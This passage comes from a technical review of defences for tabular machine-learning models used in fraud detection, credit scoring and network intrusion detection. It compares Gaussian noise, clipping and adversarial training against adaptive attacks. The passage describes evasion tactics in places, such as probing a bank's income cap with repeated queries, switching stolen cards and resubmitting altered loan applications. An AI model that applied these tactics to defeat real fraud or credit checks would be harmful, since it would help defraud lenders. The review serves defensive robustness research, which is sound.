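Atif and Ali tested XGBoost and RoBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned to read each row as text. The test set had 15,000 attacked flows and 15,000 unchanged benign flows. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

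| Share of the distance moved | F1, XGBoost | F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 0.10 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 0.20 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 0.40 | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 0.70 | 0.655 | 0.925 |

At its worst, XGBoost detected only 45% of the malicious flows, and the attack needed no gradients or queries. RoBERTa was much more robust, but Atif and Ali trained it only once, so chance may account for part of the difference. XGBoost's score recovers as the distance grows from 0.20 to 0.40, so moving farther does not always help the attacker. An attacker who chose the best distance for each flow would do at least as much damage as any row of the table shows.

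These results may also overstate the danger because, as Atif and Ali note, their projection excludes only obviously impossible flows, and a real attacker might be unable to send many of the others. A flow can stop working as an attack once it resembles normal traffic. In 2021 Sheatsley and colleagues addressed this by keeping each feature within the range seen for the original class of attack. For example, a flood of requests had to keep a packet rate between about 0.75 and 1 on a normalised scale. A defender cannot clip to such ranges without knowing the class of each row before the model predicts it.

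### Raw fields and engineered features

Fraud models usually score more than the fields a customer supplies. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, describe a card-fraud system with about 250 engineered features, including counts and averages over earlier payments. A fraudster can change raw fields such as the amount, time, location or card, but cannot directly edit the engineered features that the system then computes.

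An attack that changes engineered features directly may produce values that don't match the card's real payment history. Raising the number of payments in the last 24 hours from 5 to 12, for example, would require seven more payments in that period, which would change other features too. If the attacker changes raw fields instead, the features computed from them stay consistent. For example, if a card's payments in the last hour total €1,200, including the current one, and the fraudster cuts the current payment from €100 to €50, the total becomes €1,150.

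The stage at which the bank clips therefore matters. If it clips raw fields before computing anything else, it computes every engineered feature from the same clipped values. If it clips only the engineered features, a €1 million payment may have its amount capped but still distort the card's average and standard deviation, which the bank uses to compute features for later payments.

Clipping only the raw fields can still let extreme values through in derived features. Suppose the bank adds the ratio of loan to income as a feature. A loan of €20,000 and an income of €1 are both within their ranges, but the ratio is 20,000. The bank needs a separate bound on the ratio, but a clipped ratio no longer equals the loan divided by the income. A flag on such rows would record that the original ratio was out of bounds.

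Neither kind of clipping stops a fraudster who switches to another stolen card. The payment count for the new card goes back to 1, one of the feature's most common values. When Melo and colleagues searched for successful attacks, card resets and card switches were especially effective, even though they assigned these changes the highest costs in their experiments.

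## Results on tabular data, compared with adversarial training

The most direct tests of Gaussian noise on tabular data come from network intrusion detection, and some combine the noise with other defences. Roshan (2026), in *A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a detector with both Gaussian noise and adversarial training. FGSM cut the undefended detector's accuracy to 26.49%, while the defended detector had 96.57% accuracy under the same attack. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, accuracy was 49.61% for the undefended detector and 89.20% for the defended one.

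These results don't show how much the noise contributed. Measuring that would require two more detectors, one trained only with noise and one only with adversarial training, and Roshan's abstract gives results for neither. It is also unclear from the abstract whether Roshan ran the attacks again on the defended detector. If Roshan reused rows made to fool the undefended detector, the test measures only how well those rows transfer to the defended one.

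The attack settings were also very small. Roshan varied ε for FGSM and a confidence setting for the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.0001 to 0.0009. The confidence setting controls how decisively the altered row must be misclassified, so at these values the row may lie only just past the decision boundary. If the features run from 0 to 1, an FGSM change of 0.0009 in a packet count that ranges up to 500 is less than half a packet, and rounding to a whole number would undo it.

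*An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* combines even more defences for intrusion detection: adversarial training, Gaussian noise, label smoothing (training on labels slightly less certain than 0 and 1), and a network that cleans each incoming row before classification. Showing that the noise contributes to a good result would require a second experiment that removes only the noise.

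### Gaussian noise alone on network traffic

An earlier study, *Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* (Roshan, Zafar and Haque, 2023), did test noise separately. It used part of the CIC-IDS2017 network data, with 79 columns, and a neural network with four hidden layers. The test set had 43,193 benign flows and 47,667 malicious ones. The network was 98.54% accurate on clean rows.

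The experiments used four attacks. FGSM and PGD had an L∞ budget of 0.003. JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map attack, changes the few features that most affect the output. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimised the L2 size of the change and had no fixed budget. The three defences were adversarial training, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, and a "high confidence" filter that accepts only outputs above a cutoff, set here to 0.05.

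| Attack | No defence | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | High-confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.59% | 95.71% | 98.70% | 98.70% |
| PGD | 56.81% | 95.82% | 98.68% | 98.68% |
| JSMA | 66.58% | 97.30% | 98.47% | 98.47% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.74% | 74.11% | 71.56% | 71.52% |

Noise training comes within three percentage points of adversarial training on the first three attacks and does slightly better on the fourth. The gap looks larger when measured in missed malicious flows, which matter most to a network operator. Under FGSM, the undefended network missed 35,354 of the 47,667 malicious flows, the noise-trained network 2,797, and the adversarially trained network 101.

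These results, though the best for Gaussian noise on tabular data, are probably weak evidence that the noise itself helps, because Roshan and colleagues made the attacked rows once, against the original network, and tested every defended network on those same rows. An attacker with access to the noise-trained network would have used that network's gradient instead.

The results for the high-confidence filter show how misleading this kind of test can be. With a cutoff of 0.05, the filter can discard only outputs below 5%. The network already classifies those flows as benign, so discarding them cannot turn a missed attack into a detected one. Yet accuracy under FGSM rose from 57.59% to 98.70%, so something other than the filter produced the improvement. Most likely, the filter was applied to the adversarially trained network, because its results match those of adversarial training almost exactly,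 down to the same 101, 85 and 102 missed attacks under FGSM, JSMA and PGD.

The same could be true of the noise, which was very weak. The ratio setting for noisy rows was 0.01. If that means one noisy row for every hundred originals, the training set of 102,216 flows gained only about a thousand. In linear regression, adding noise of σ = 0.01 to every row is equivalent to a ridge penalty of 0.0001, the same strength as the network's existing weight penalty. Noise on 1% of rows would add about a hundredth of that. The comparison is rough for a neural network, but so little noise seems unlikely to close most of the gap between 57.59% and 98.54%.

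Retraining alone may have closed the gap. Retraining a network from a different random starting point shifts its boundary slightly, so rows that barely cross the old boundary can fall on the correct side of the new one. This could be tested by training a second network without noise and giving it the same attacked rows. If it also scored around 95%, the noise would have contributed almost nothing.

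*A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System* (Roshan, Zafar and Haque, 2023) includes pseudo-code for adversarial training that creates attacked rows from the test data, trains the defended network on them, and then tests it on the same rows. The pseudo-code of the larger study does the same. If the real code followed it, the 98.70% measures how well the network learned rows it had already seen. Adversarial training also ran for 100 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the original network.

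The two papers report the same clean accuracy and the same four accuracies after adversarial training, but one describes a network with three hidden layers and the other a network with four, so at least one description is probably wrong.

PGD was hardly a separate test from FGSM either. Its step size of 10 was more than 3,000 times the budget of 0.003, so nearly every step moved the features far outside the permitted set, and the projection returned them to the edge of that set. PGD therefore could not make the small corrections that normally distinguish it from FGSM, and the two attacks gave almost the same accuracy in every column of the table.

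### Salt-and-pepper corruption on loan data

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested a different kind of random change. They used nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans with 28 features, scaled the numeric features to between 0 and 1, and trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a network that uses attention to combine features). They trained one version of each model on clean data and five with altered rows added, which made up 20% of the training data. They then tested all six versions on every kind of change.

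The gradient attacks could change only four numeric features: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of that credit in use. FGSM and PGD had an L∞ budget of 0.1, and PGD took 40 steps of 0.01. DeepFool had no fixed budget. Each attack was meant to make the model predict repayment for a loan that would default.

Salt-and-pepper corruption is untargeted and needs no gradient. It sets a random tenth of the values to their column's minimum or maximum. It can also replace the loan's purpose or the applicant's postcode with another valid category.

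Salt-and-pepper corruption moves randomly chosen values to an end of their range, while Gaussian noise changes every value, usually by a little. If salt-and-pepper picks each of the four numeric values with a probability of 10%, about 66% of rows keep all four unchanged. For a feature at 0.5, the root-mean-square change is 0.16. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.16 has the same root-mean-square change, but it moves a value by 0.5 or more in only about one draw in 500, compared with one in ten for salt-and-pepper.

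Salt-and-pepper corruption also differs from Gaussian noise in its average change. A value at 0 can only go up and a value at 1 can only go down, so the corruption pulls the average towards the middle of the range and the ridge regression formula no longer applies. Training on it discourages a model from depending on any single self-reported value, while Gaussian noise mainly discourages steep changes in the output close to each row.

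The table below gives the neural network's area under the ROC curve (AUC), with accuracy in brackets. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random repaid loan above a random default. Accuracy is a weak measure here because a lender that approved everyone would be right about 80% of the time.

| Rows added in training | Clean test | PGD | Salt-and-pepper | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 (81.5%) | 0.872 (80.0%) | 0.855 (78.6%) | 0.878 (81.0%) |
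| PGD | 0.895 (83.5%) | 0.959 (87.0%) | 0.854 (80.6%) | 0.895 (83.0%) |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.898 (81.9%) | 0.862 (80.1%) | 0.873 (79.8%) | 0.872 (81.0%) |
| All kinds | 0.899 (83.4%) | 0.915 (84.3%) | 0.867 (80.7%) | 0.898 (83.1%) |

Training on salt-and-pepper rows raised the AUC under the same corruption by 0.018 for the neural network, 0.015 for the transformer and 0.002 for logistic regression. It gave no protection against PGD. With this training, the share of attacked defaults caught fell from 69.7% to 66.5% for the neural network and from 65.6% to 62.5% for the transformer. PGD training did not improve the AUC under salt-and-pepper corruption. Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same pattern on loans from Prosper, another lending platform. They recommend mixing several kinds of altered rows when the lender doesn't know what attackers will do.

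Gaussian noise, which Niewzwaag and colleagues did not test, might not do as badly. Noise protects best when an attacker can change few features, and here the attacker could change only four numeric ones.

### Models that learn to spot the attack

The large gains from PGD training seem inflated. The trained neural network's AUC was higher on attacked rows (0.959) than on clean ones (0.895). Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attacks shift the changeable features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise.

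The design of the test makes this especially easy. Each model classified the same share of repaid loans correctly on clean and FGSM rows, which indicates that the attack altered only the defaults. Any sign of tampering therefore identified a row as a default. After FGSM training, the transformer caught 94.4% of attacked defaults, but the share of unaltered defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. Borrowers who would go on to default were therefore more likely to be approved if their applications were unaltered.

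The logistic regression results also show that the attacks used another model's gradient, presumably that of the model trained on clean data, rather than the defended model's own. After FGSM training, the logistic regression caught 71.0% of defaults on clean rows and 86.8% on attacked ones. An attack using its own gradient could not have increased the number of defaults caught, because an FGSM step towards "repaid" on a linear model always raises the score for "repaid".

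This also weakens Niewzwaag and colleagues' conclusion that the smaller gains from DeepFool training reflect a real hardening of the boundary. They base it on the fact that DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. But the DeepFool-trained logistic regression caught 76.8% of defaults under DeepFool and 76.5% without it, whereas an attack aimed at that model's own boundary should have lowered the figure.

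A change of 0.1 in this study could also be very large. Annual income ranged from $0 to $8.7 million, with a median of $64,000, before Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values. On that scale, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of about $870,000, though removing the outliers will have reduced that figure.

On clean data, all three models reached an AUC of about 0.90, while five neural networks and XGBoost reached 0.71 to 0.72 on the version of Lending Club in the benchmark described next. The researchers who prepared that version warn that many other versions leak information about the outcome into the features. The newer dataset may have such a leak, although the difference in AUC does not prove it. If it does, and the gradient attacks cannot change the leaking column, the models will look more robust than they are.

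### Augmentation and adversarial training in TabularBench

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report the largest comparison of defences for tabular networks. Their benchmark covers more than 200 models and five tasks: credit scoring on Lending Club data, and detecting phishing pages, botnet traffic, malware and intensive-care patients at risk of dying. They trained five kinds of neural network on each task, with and without adversarial training, and with and without extra training rows.

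The extra rows came from six methods, none of which was Gaussian noise. Five of them (WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE) train a separate model to generate realistic new rows. Cutmix is simpler and builds each new row from two rows of the same class, taking half the features from one and half from the other. Simonetto and colleagues limited the benchmark to adversarial training, alone or with augmentation, because they regard it as the only reliable kind of defence.

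They tested every model with the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which combines their gradient attack with the slower MOEVA search, under an L2 budget of 0.5. The percentages below are the shares of bad loans or phishing pages that each model still caught under attack.

| Task | Network | No defence | Cutmix only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabTransformer | 7.9% | 7.3% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
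| Credit | RLN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Credit | VIME | 2.4% | 2.0% | 10.4% | 52.9% |
| Credit | STG | 53.6% | 22.2% | 12.1% | 36.2% |
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 8.9% | 1.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Phishing | RLN | 10.8% | 8.6% | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| Phishing | VIME | 49.5% | 46.7% | 69.8% | 68.6% |
| Phishing | STG | 58.0% | 39.7% | 90.0% | 42.7% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy in seven of these eight cases, while Cutmix alone raised it in none. The generated rows did little better on the credit task, where none of the six augmentations alone brought TabTransformer, RLN or VIME above 10.1% robust accuracy. On phishing, CTGAN alone raised TabTransformer from 8.9% to 25.3% and RLN from 10.8% to 21.9%, less than half of what adversarial training achieved.

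TabNet, a network that selects features in several steps, is the exception. On the phishing task, its robust accuracy against this attack was 11.0% without a defence, 89.3% with Cutmix alone and 91.8% with adversarial training. Cutmix, an augmentation that takes little computation, did better overall because it lowered accuracy on all pages much less. The ordinary network classified 94.6% of them correctly, the Cutmix version 86.0% and the adversarially trained version 70.0%.

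Cutmix often helped when Simonetto and colleagues added it to adversarial training. It was the best augmentation in 7 of 20 comparisons, more than any of the generators. Combining augmentation with adversarial training also made models more robust to larger changes. On phishing, when the L2 budget rose from 0.5 to 5, the best TabNet model with both defences kept more than 40% robust accuracy, while TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to zero.

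Most augmentations failed on their own, but this is only indirect evidence about Gaussian noise. Generators are designed to produce rows that could occur in the real data, so they add few examples in the empty space around it. Kindermans and Staats attributed the protection in their curve experiment to filling that space with labelled examples, as noise does. Cutmix can produce unrealistic combinations, but each value comes from a real row, and the new row may be far from both of the rows it combines.

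TabTransformer's designers claim that its way of representing categories makes it more robust to noisy inputs. The benchmark's attack, which uses worst-case rather than random changes, still left it with less than 10% robust accuracy on both tasks in the table.

Defences had little room to improve robustness on two of the tasks. Every malware detector kept at least 93% robust accuracy without any defence, and so did three of the five botnet detectors. The malware data have 24,222 features, most of them linked by constraints. A defence tested only on these data would have appeared effective even if it had no effect.

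### High robust accuracy from refusing almost everyone

TabularBench measures robust accuracy only on the harmful class, so a model can score well by predicting that class too often. In the extreme case, a TabNet credit model trained adversarially with rows generated by GOGGLE predicted that every applicant would default. No attack could get a bad loan approved, so its robust accuracy was 100%, but its overall accuracy was 20.1%, the share of loans that did default. Several other TabNet models predicted no defaults and had a robust accuracy of zero.

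STG with adversarial training and CTGAN rows kept 81.2% robust accuracy on the credit task, one of the highest figures there, but much of this apparent robustness came from rejecting applicants. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 63% of all applicants as future defaults, and it classified only 50.5% of applicants correctly.

The opposite happened to STG with adversarial training alone. It caught only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack, so the attack contributed little to its low robust accuracy of 12.1%.

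Other gains pass this check. Adding Cutmix to adversarial training raised VIME's robust accuracy on the credit task from 10.4% to 52.9%, while its overall accuracy rose from 65.1% to 68.2% and it flagged fewer applicants. Tests of Gaussian noise would need the same check, because noise can also change how often a model flags inputs. One solution is to set the models' thresholds so that they all refuse the same share of honest applicants, and then compare how many attacks succeed.

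### Counting the computation

Zantedeschi and colleagues also say Gaussian noise takes little computation because, unlike adversarial training, it needs no retraining. This is true only for a new model. A bank that already uses a model must retrain it to add noise, as it would for adversarial training.

The difference in cost depends on what researchers mean by adversarial training. Niewzwaag and colleagues appear to have made their altered rows once and mixed them in, which takes far less computation than the full method, with its new search at every update. Counting one forward and one backward pass through the network as one unit, and ignoring small overheads, the methods compare as follows:

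| Method | Units per row, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Fresh Gaussian noise in each batch | 1 |
| Cutmix with one extra row per real row | 2 |
| PGD rows made once (20% of rows, 40 steps, 20 epochs) | 1.4 |
| Adversarial training with 10 new PGD steps per update | 11 |
| Adversarial training with 40 new PGD steps per update | 41 |

The figure of 1.4 comes from the settings of the Lending Club study, where forty steps on a fifth of the rows add the equivalent of eight passes through the data to the 20 passes (epochs) of training. Gaussian noise therefore saves much less computation relative to this version of adversarial training than relative to the full one. However, in this version the altered rows go out of date as the model changes, so the model can recognise old attacks, as the loan models did, but may not resist new ones.

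Generators such as CTGAN take more work to use than Cutmix because they need to be trained and tuned first. Simonetto and colleagues then generated 100 synthetic rows for every real one, which came to over a million for a phishing dataset of 11,430 pages.

The fairest comparison for Gaussian noise may be with the faster adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, which took about as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10. If it worked equally well on a tabular network, noise would save almost no training time, and the choice between them would depend on robustness. This faster method is not available for boosted trees.

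### Clipping and the missing comparison

None of these studies measures clipping by itself or compares four otherwise identical models (ordinary, with noise, with clipping and with both) by rerunning the attack against each one. For simple clipping to the training range, though, the result can often be predicted from how researchers built their attacks.

In TabularBench, the valid range of each Lending Club feature runs from the lowest to the highest value in the training data, and an attacked row outside those ranges counts as a failed attack. Clipping to the same ranges would therefore leave every successful attack on the credit models unchanged. Salt-and-pepper corruption also stays in range, because it sets values to the minimum or maximum. In the 2023 intrusion study, Roshan and colleagues used clip values of −0.98 and 0.99 for the noise defence and report the same limits for the FGSM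 rows, so clipping would not have altered those rows either.

Tighter bounds could make a substantial difference on columns with a few very large values. In the Lending Club data before outlier removal, an applicant who earns the median of $64,000 and has a budget of 0.1 could claim an income of about $935,000. Capping incomes at $250,000 would reduce the increase in the model's input by almost four fifths, from $871,000 to $186,000. Whether that would stop the attack depends on how much the model still responds to income between $64,000 and $250,000, which cannot be worked out from the published results.

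The order of capping and scaling also matters. If the lender caps incomes before scaling them from 0 to 1, an attack budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change an income by up to $25,000 instead of $871,000. The capped model would then look far more robust, mostly because its attacker was 35 times weaker. A fair comparison would give the attacker the same dollar budget against both models.

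## Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. For noise training, this means knowing the retrained model's parameters, and for clipping, it means knowing the bounds and the stage at which the bank applies them.

A defence needs to be tested against attacks designed for the defended model, because a fraudster who faces a new model will make new rows to evade it. Adversarial rows made for the old model can fail simply because the model was retrained, as may have happened in Roshan and colleagues' noise test.

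Keeping the defence secret gives little protection. Suppose the bank caps income and returns a score for each application. The score stops rising once income reaches the cap, so an attacker can submit an income of €10 million and then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the cap. This locates the cap to within €1,000 in about 15 queries.

The ten attackers in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* differ in their access to the model, their access to the training data, and their knowledge of the rules that define a valid row. The strongest attacker has all three, while the weakest has only other data from the same distribution. A defence that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands the other nine, but a defence that withstands the weakest may still fail against the others.

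### The attack on the 2017 defence

Zantedeschi and colleagues combined Gaussian noise training with an activation capped at 1, and measured large gains against FGSM and transferred attacks. Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the defence with a stronger attack in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description, using the same noise levels.

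Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0 )

Z(x′) lists the network's raw scores for the classes. The second term is positive while another class scores higher than t, and zero otherwise. The attack tries different values of c to find the smallest change that still works. Raw scores help because a very confident network's probabilities barely change when the input changes slightly, so their gradient is close to zero.

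In the four-feature credit model, this attack would move the refused applicant straight to the decision boundary, a distance of 0.12. It would raise income by €4,800, reduce the loan by €2,400, remove about one late payment from the record, and add half a year to the credit history.

Carlini and Wagner ran the unmodified attack on the first 1,000 test images, targeting a random wrong class for each. It succeeded on 100% of them, with or without the defence. The table gives the average L2 change it needed.

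| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded activation only | 2.14 (+5%) | 0.58 (+4%) |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.66 (+30%) | 0.66 (+18%) |
| Both | 2.58 (+26%) | 0.67 (+20%) |

The paper's text gives a 30% increase for the full defence on MNIST, but the measured distances give 26% for the full defence and 30% for noise training alone. Adding the bounded activation slightly weakened the noise-trained network on MNIST and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

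The 100% success rate is less informative than it sounds, because the attack had no limit on how much it could change an image. Without a limit, a good search should be able to get any image classified as any class the network ever predicts. The result does show that an attacker can use the gradients of a noise-trained network to find adversarial examples. The distances measure how much protection the noise gave.

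These distances refute the claim of security. Zantedeschi and colleagues claimed that attacks on their network would be visible to a person, though they did not promise perfect protection. Carlini and Wagner found the altered images no easier to spot than those that fooled an undefended network. Noise training had more than doubled the change needed to fool the network on MNIST in the original FGSM test, but increased it by 30% against the stronger attack. This comparison is rough because the two experiments measured distance differently and only the second required the network to choose a particular wrong class.

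The defence still provides a modest benefit against this attack, since the required change rose by a fifth to a third. At a fixed budget ε, a 30% increase protects the rows that previously needed a change between 0.77ε and ε. If the same increase held for the bank, an applicant who had to overstate income by €30,000 would have to overstate it by €39,000. The increase could be quite different on tabular data. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training raises the required change by much more.

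Carlini and Wagner also broke MagNet, which cleans or rejects inputs using autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce normal images. The defence depended partly on keeping the autoencoders' parameters secret. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders and searched for images that fooled all of them. These images also fooled the defender's separate autoencoders in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. A fraudster who knows only that a bank trains with noise could likewise train several noisy models on similar data and attack them together.

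### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the inputs that fool the model. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes) reports an extreme case on CIFAR-10. A network trained on FGSM examples classified 77.0% of images correctly under FGSM with an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 71.0% of clean images. Its accuracy was 0% under PGD with the same budget.

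Several signs can reveal the problem. An attack without gradients may beat one with full access to them, an attack with an unlimited budget may fail on some images, or accuracy may stay level as the budget grows. Gomes also lists a large gap between single-step and multi-step attacks. A model can show none of these signs and still be vulnerable to an untried attack.

There is no particular reason to expect gradient masking from noise training, because the finished model is deterministic and a neural network trained this way is as differentiable as any other. The right basic test is therefore ordinary PGD, run directly on the noise-trained model.

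Gomes also tested Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the squared slopes of the network's outputs. Bishop's result shows that training with small noise does approximately the same thing. With the strongest penalty, clean accuracy was 63.5%. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 18.5% for FGSM, 13.0% for PGD and 10.0% for AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks. Under AutoAttack, a PGD-trained network with a similar clean accuracy of 66.0% had an accuracy of 27.5%, and an ordinary network had 0%.

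The slope penalty therefore gave real protection, but only about a third as much as adversarial training. Gomes did not match the penalty to any noise level, so the ratio may differ for noise training. The figures also appear to come from only about 200 images, since all are multiples of half a percentage point.

### Noise at prediction time

If the bank adds noise when it scores a row, the gradient changes at every query, and a single gradient can point the wrong way. The attacker should average it over n noisy copies:

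g(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, x + ξᵢ, y)

Suppose one feature's gradient is normally distributed across noisy copies, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A single copy gives the correct sign 58% of the time. The average of 100 copies has a standard deviation of 0.05 and gives the correct sign 98% of the time. A PGD test that uses one copy per step would therefore often move the feature in the wrong direction and make the model look more robust than it is.

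For randomised smoothing, the tester should average the predicted probabilities over the noisy copies and differentiate that average. The vote count changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient.

The attacker can also change a row and submit it more than once. With σ = 0.1, adding €10,000 to the refused applicant's stated income and asking for €5,000 less raises the score to −0.2, which increases the chance of approval from 11.5% to 34%. Submitting the altered form three times gives a 72% chance of at least one approval. A test that submits each row once would miss more than half of these successes.

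### Zero gradients outside the box

The clipping function has a slope of 1 inside a feature's range and 0 outside it. If an attack moves a feature out of range, the gradient for that feature becomes zero, and PGD leaves the feature where it is.

Suppose a credit model uses ten savings balances, each with a weight of +1 and a lower bound of 0. An applicant has no savings and a score of −0.55. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can add 0.1 to every balance and raise the score to +0.45.

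A common form of PGD starts from a random point within the budget. On average, half the balances then start below zero, where they have no gradient, so they never move and the model receives them as 0. The others rise to 0.1. The attack succeeds only if at least six balances start above zero, which has a probability of 38%. If this attack were run once on each of many such applicants, the model would appear to have a robust accuracy of 62%, although its true robust accuracy is 0%.

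Ten random starts per applicant would reduce the error to about 1% in this example. A straight-through gradient removes the error. The attack still clips the row when it computes the prediction, but treats the slope of the clipping step as 1 when it computes the gradient. All ten balances then rise, whatever their starting points.

For L∞ budgets, the tester can also remove clipping from the model and apply it to the attack's search range instead. After clipping, feature j can take exactly the values from clip(xⱼ − ε) to clip(xⱼ + ε), so PGD can search those intervals directly. This also works for legitimate rows that lie outside percentile bounds.

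Rounding creates the same difficulty. If the bank rounds late payments to a whole number before scoring, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a straight-through gradient or a direct search over whole numbers.

### Searching without gradients

PGD run on a boosted tree model would return the original row, because the gradient is zero. The measured robust accuracy would equal the clean accuracy, however fragile the model was. Noise training and clipping don't change this, so testing either defence on trees requires a search-based attack.

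The greedy search in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* works on XGBoost as well as on neural networks. At each stage, it tries every change to a single feature and keeps the one that moves the model's score most per unit of cost. It repeats this until the decision flips or the attacker's budget runs out. Keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each stage gave almost the same success rate as keeping one. On TabNet, which PGD can also attack, the search succeeded more often than PGD with 1,000 steps.

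The search tries numeric features only at points on a grid, so it can miss a narrow gap. The tree model that approves incomes between €51,000 and €51,200 would pass a test that tried steps of €5,000. A tester who can read the trees should use their thresholds to choose the test values. The output is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so one value from each interval covers every change to a single feature. When the attacker can change many features, there are too many combinations to check them all.

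### How weak attacks flatter tabular models

Gradient attacks can fail on tabular data even when the model has ordinary gradients, because most steps produce invalid rows. To discourage this, constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss that the attacker tries to raise. In the Lending Club data, for example, the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts, and the penalty for breaking this rule is the size of the excess.

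CPGD divides its run into seven stages with steps of ε/10, ε/100 and so on. If the steps have exactly these lengths, a ten-step run covers only 11% of the perturbation budget ε, and the attack needs about 70 steps to cover all of it.

Simonetto and colleagues replaced this fixed schedule with an adaptive one in CAPGD. The attack begins with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Each move combines the new step with part of the previous one to steady the direction. CAPGD also repairs the row after every step. It starts once from the original row and once from a random nearby row, in case the first start leads only to invalid rows.

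These changes transformed the results on phishing pages, using undefended networks, an L2 budget of 0.5 and 63 features:

| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| RLN | 94.4% | 92.8% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 10.8% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
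| TabNet | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% |

An undefended TabTransformer has a robust accuracy of 91.9% under CPGD, so someone who tested a noise-trained one with CPGD alone could report a figure above 90% and wrongly credit the noise. Across four datasets, CAPGD fooled the models on every row where CPGD or LowProFool, another gradient attack, succeeded, and on 6,597 others.

MOEVA, the evolutionary search, needs only the model's outputs. It keeps a population of candidate rows, alters and combines them, and selects those that come closest to fooling the model while staying valid and near the original. It succeeded on 953 rows that CAPGD and a graph search missed, while CAPGD succeeded on 477 that the other two missed. The full attack, CAA, therefore runs CAPGD first and then uses MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. For TabTransformer on the phishing data, CAA took 17 seconds, compared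 with 75 for MOEVA alone.

The search stage matters most on the botnet data, which have 360 constraints. Gradient attacks did not flip any of the five networks' predictions. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 0%, VIME's from 95.1% to 40.8%, and RLN's from 97.8% to 94.0%. It had no effect on TabTransformer or STG.

When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the length of the search to 200 rounds, the robust accuracy of RLN and VIME fell below 40%, and at 1,000 rounds it reached zero. RLN was one of the undefended botnet detectors that had seemed too robust for a defence to improve much. A larger perturbation budget or more gradient steps made little difference. TabTransformer and STG remained robust, though an even longer or better search might break them too.

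### Recent attack results

Recent benchmarks show how much attack results depend on the attacker's settings. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ran five gradient attacks on four kinds of undefended model and 11 datasets, with random Gaussian noise as a baseline. On the numerical datasets, FGSM often did about as well as PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which had completely broken the 2017 defence, sometimes barely beat random noise.

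The attack's short search probably explains much of this. He and colleagues gave it ten optimisation steps for each of ten values of c, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps against MagNet. On two datasets, the attack changed no features against logistic regression, even though an exact formula gives the smallest change that flips a linear model's prediction. He and colleagues found logistic regression the most vulnerable of the four models on numerical data, so the attack failed even though the model was vulnerable. A noise-trained model tested with the same settings could have appeared almost immune.

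On the breast cancer data, some attacks on a transformer succeeded less often when the budget grew. A perfect attack could not do worse with a larger budget, because it could still make every change the smaller budget allowed. He and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible cause. A tester should count a row as broken at a large budget if an attack broke it at any smaller budget.

Another weakness was in the categorical columns. Against neural networks, FGSM changed at most 1% of the one-hot columns, while PGD changed about half. PGD's random start is a simpler explanation for this difference than its projection step, which He and colleagues credit. Random shifts to columns at 0 are negative about half the time, and clipping to the 0-to-1 range would undo only those shifts. If this explanation is right, PGD's changes to these columns were mostly noise, and the gradients contributed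 almost nothing.

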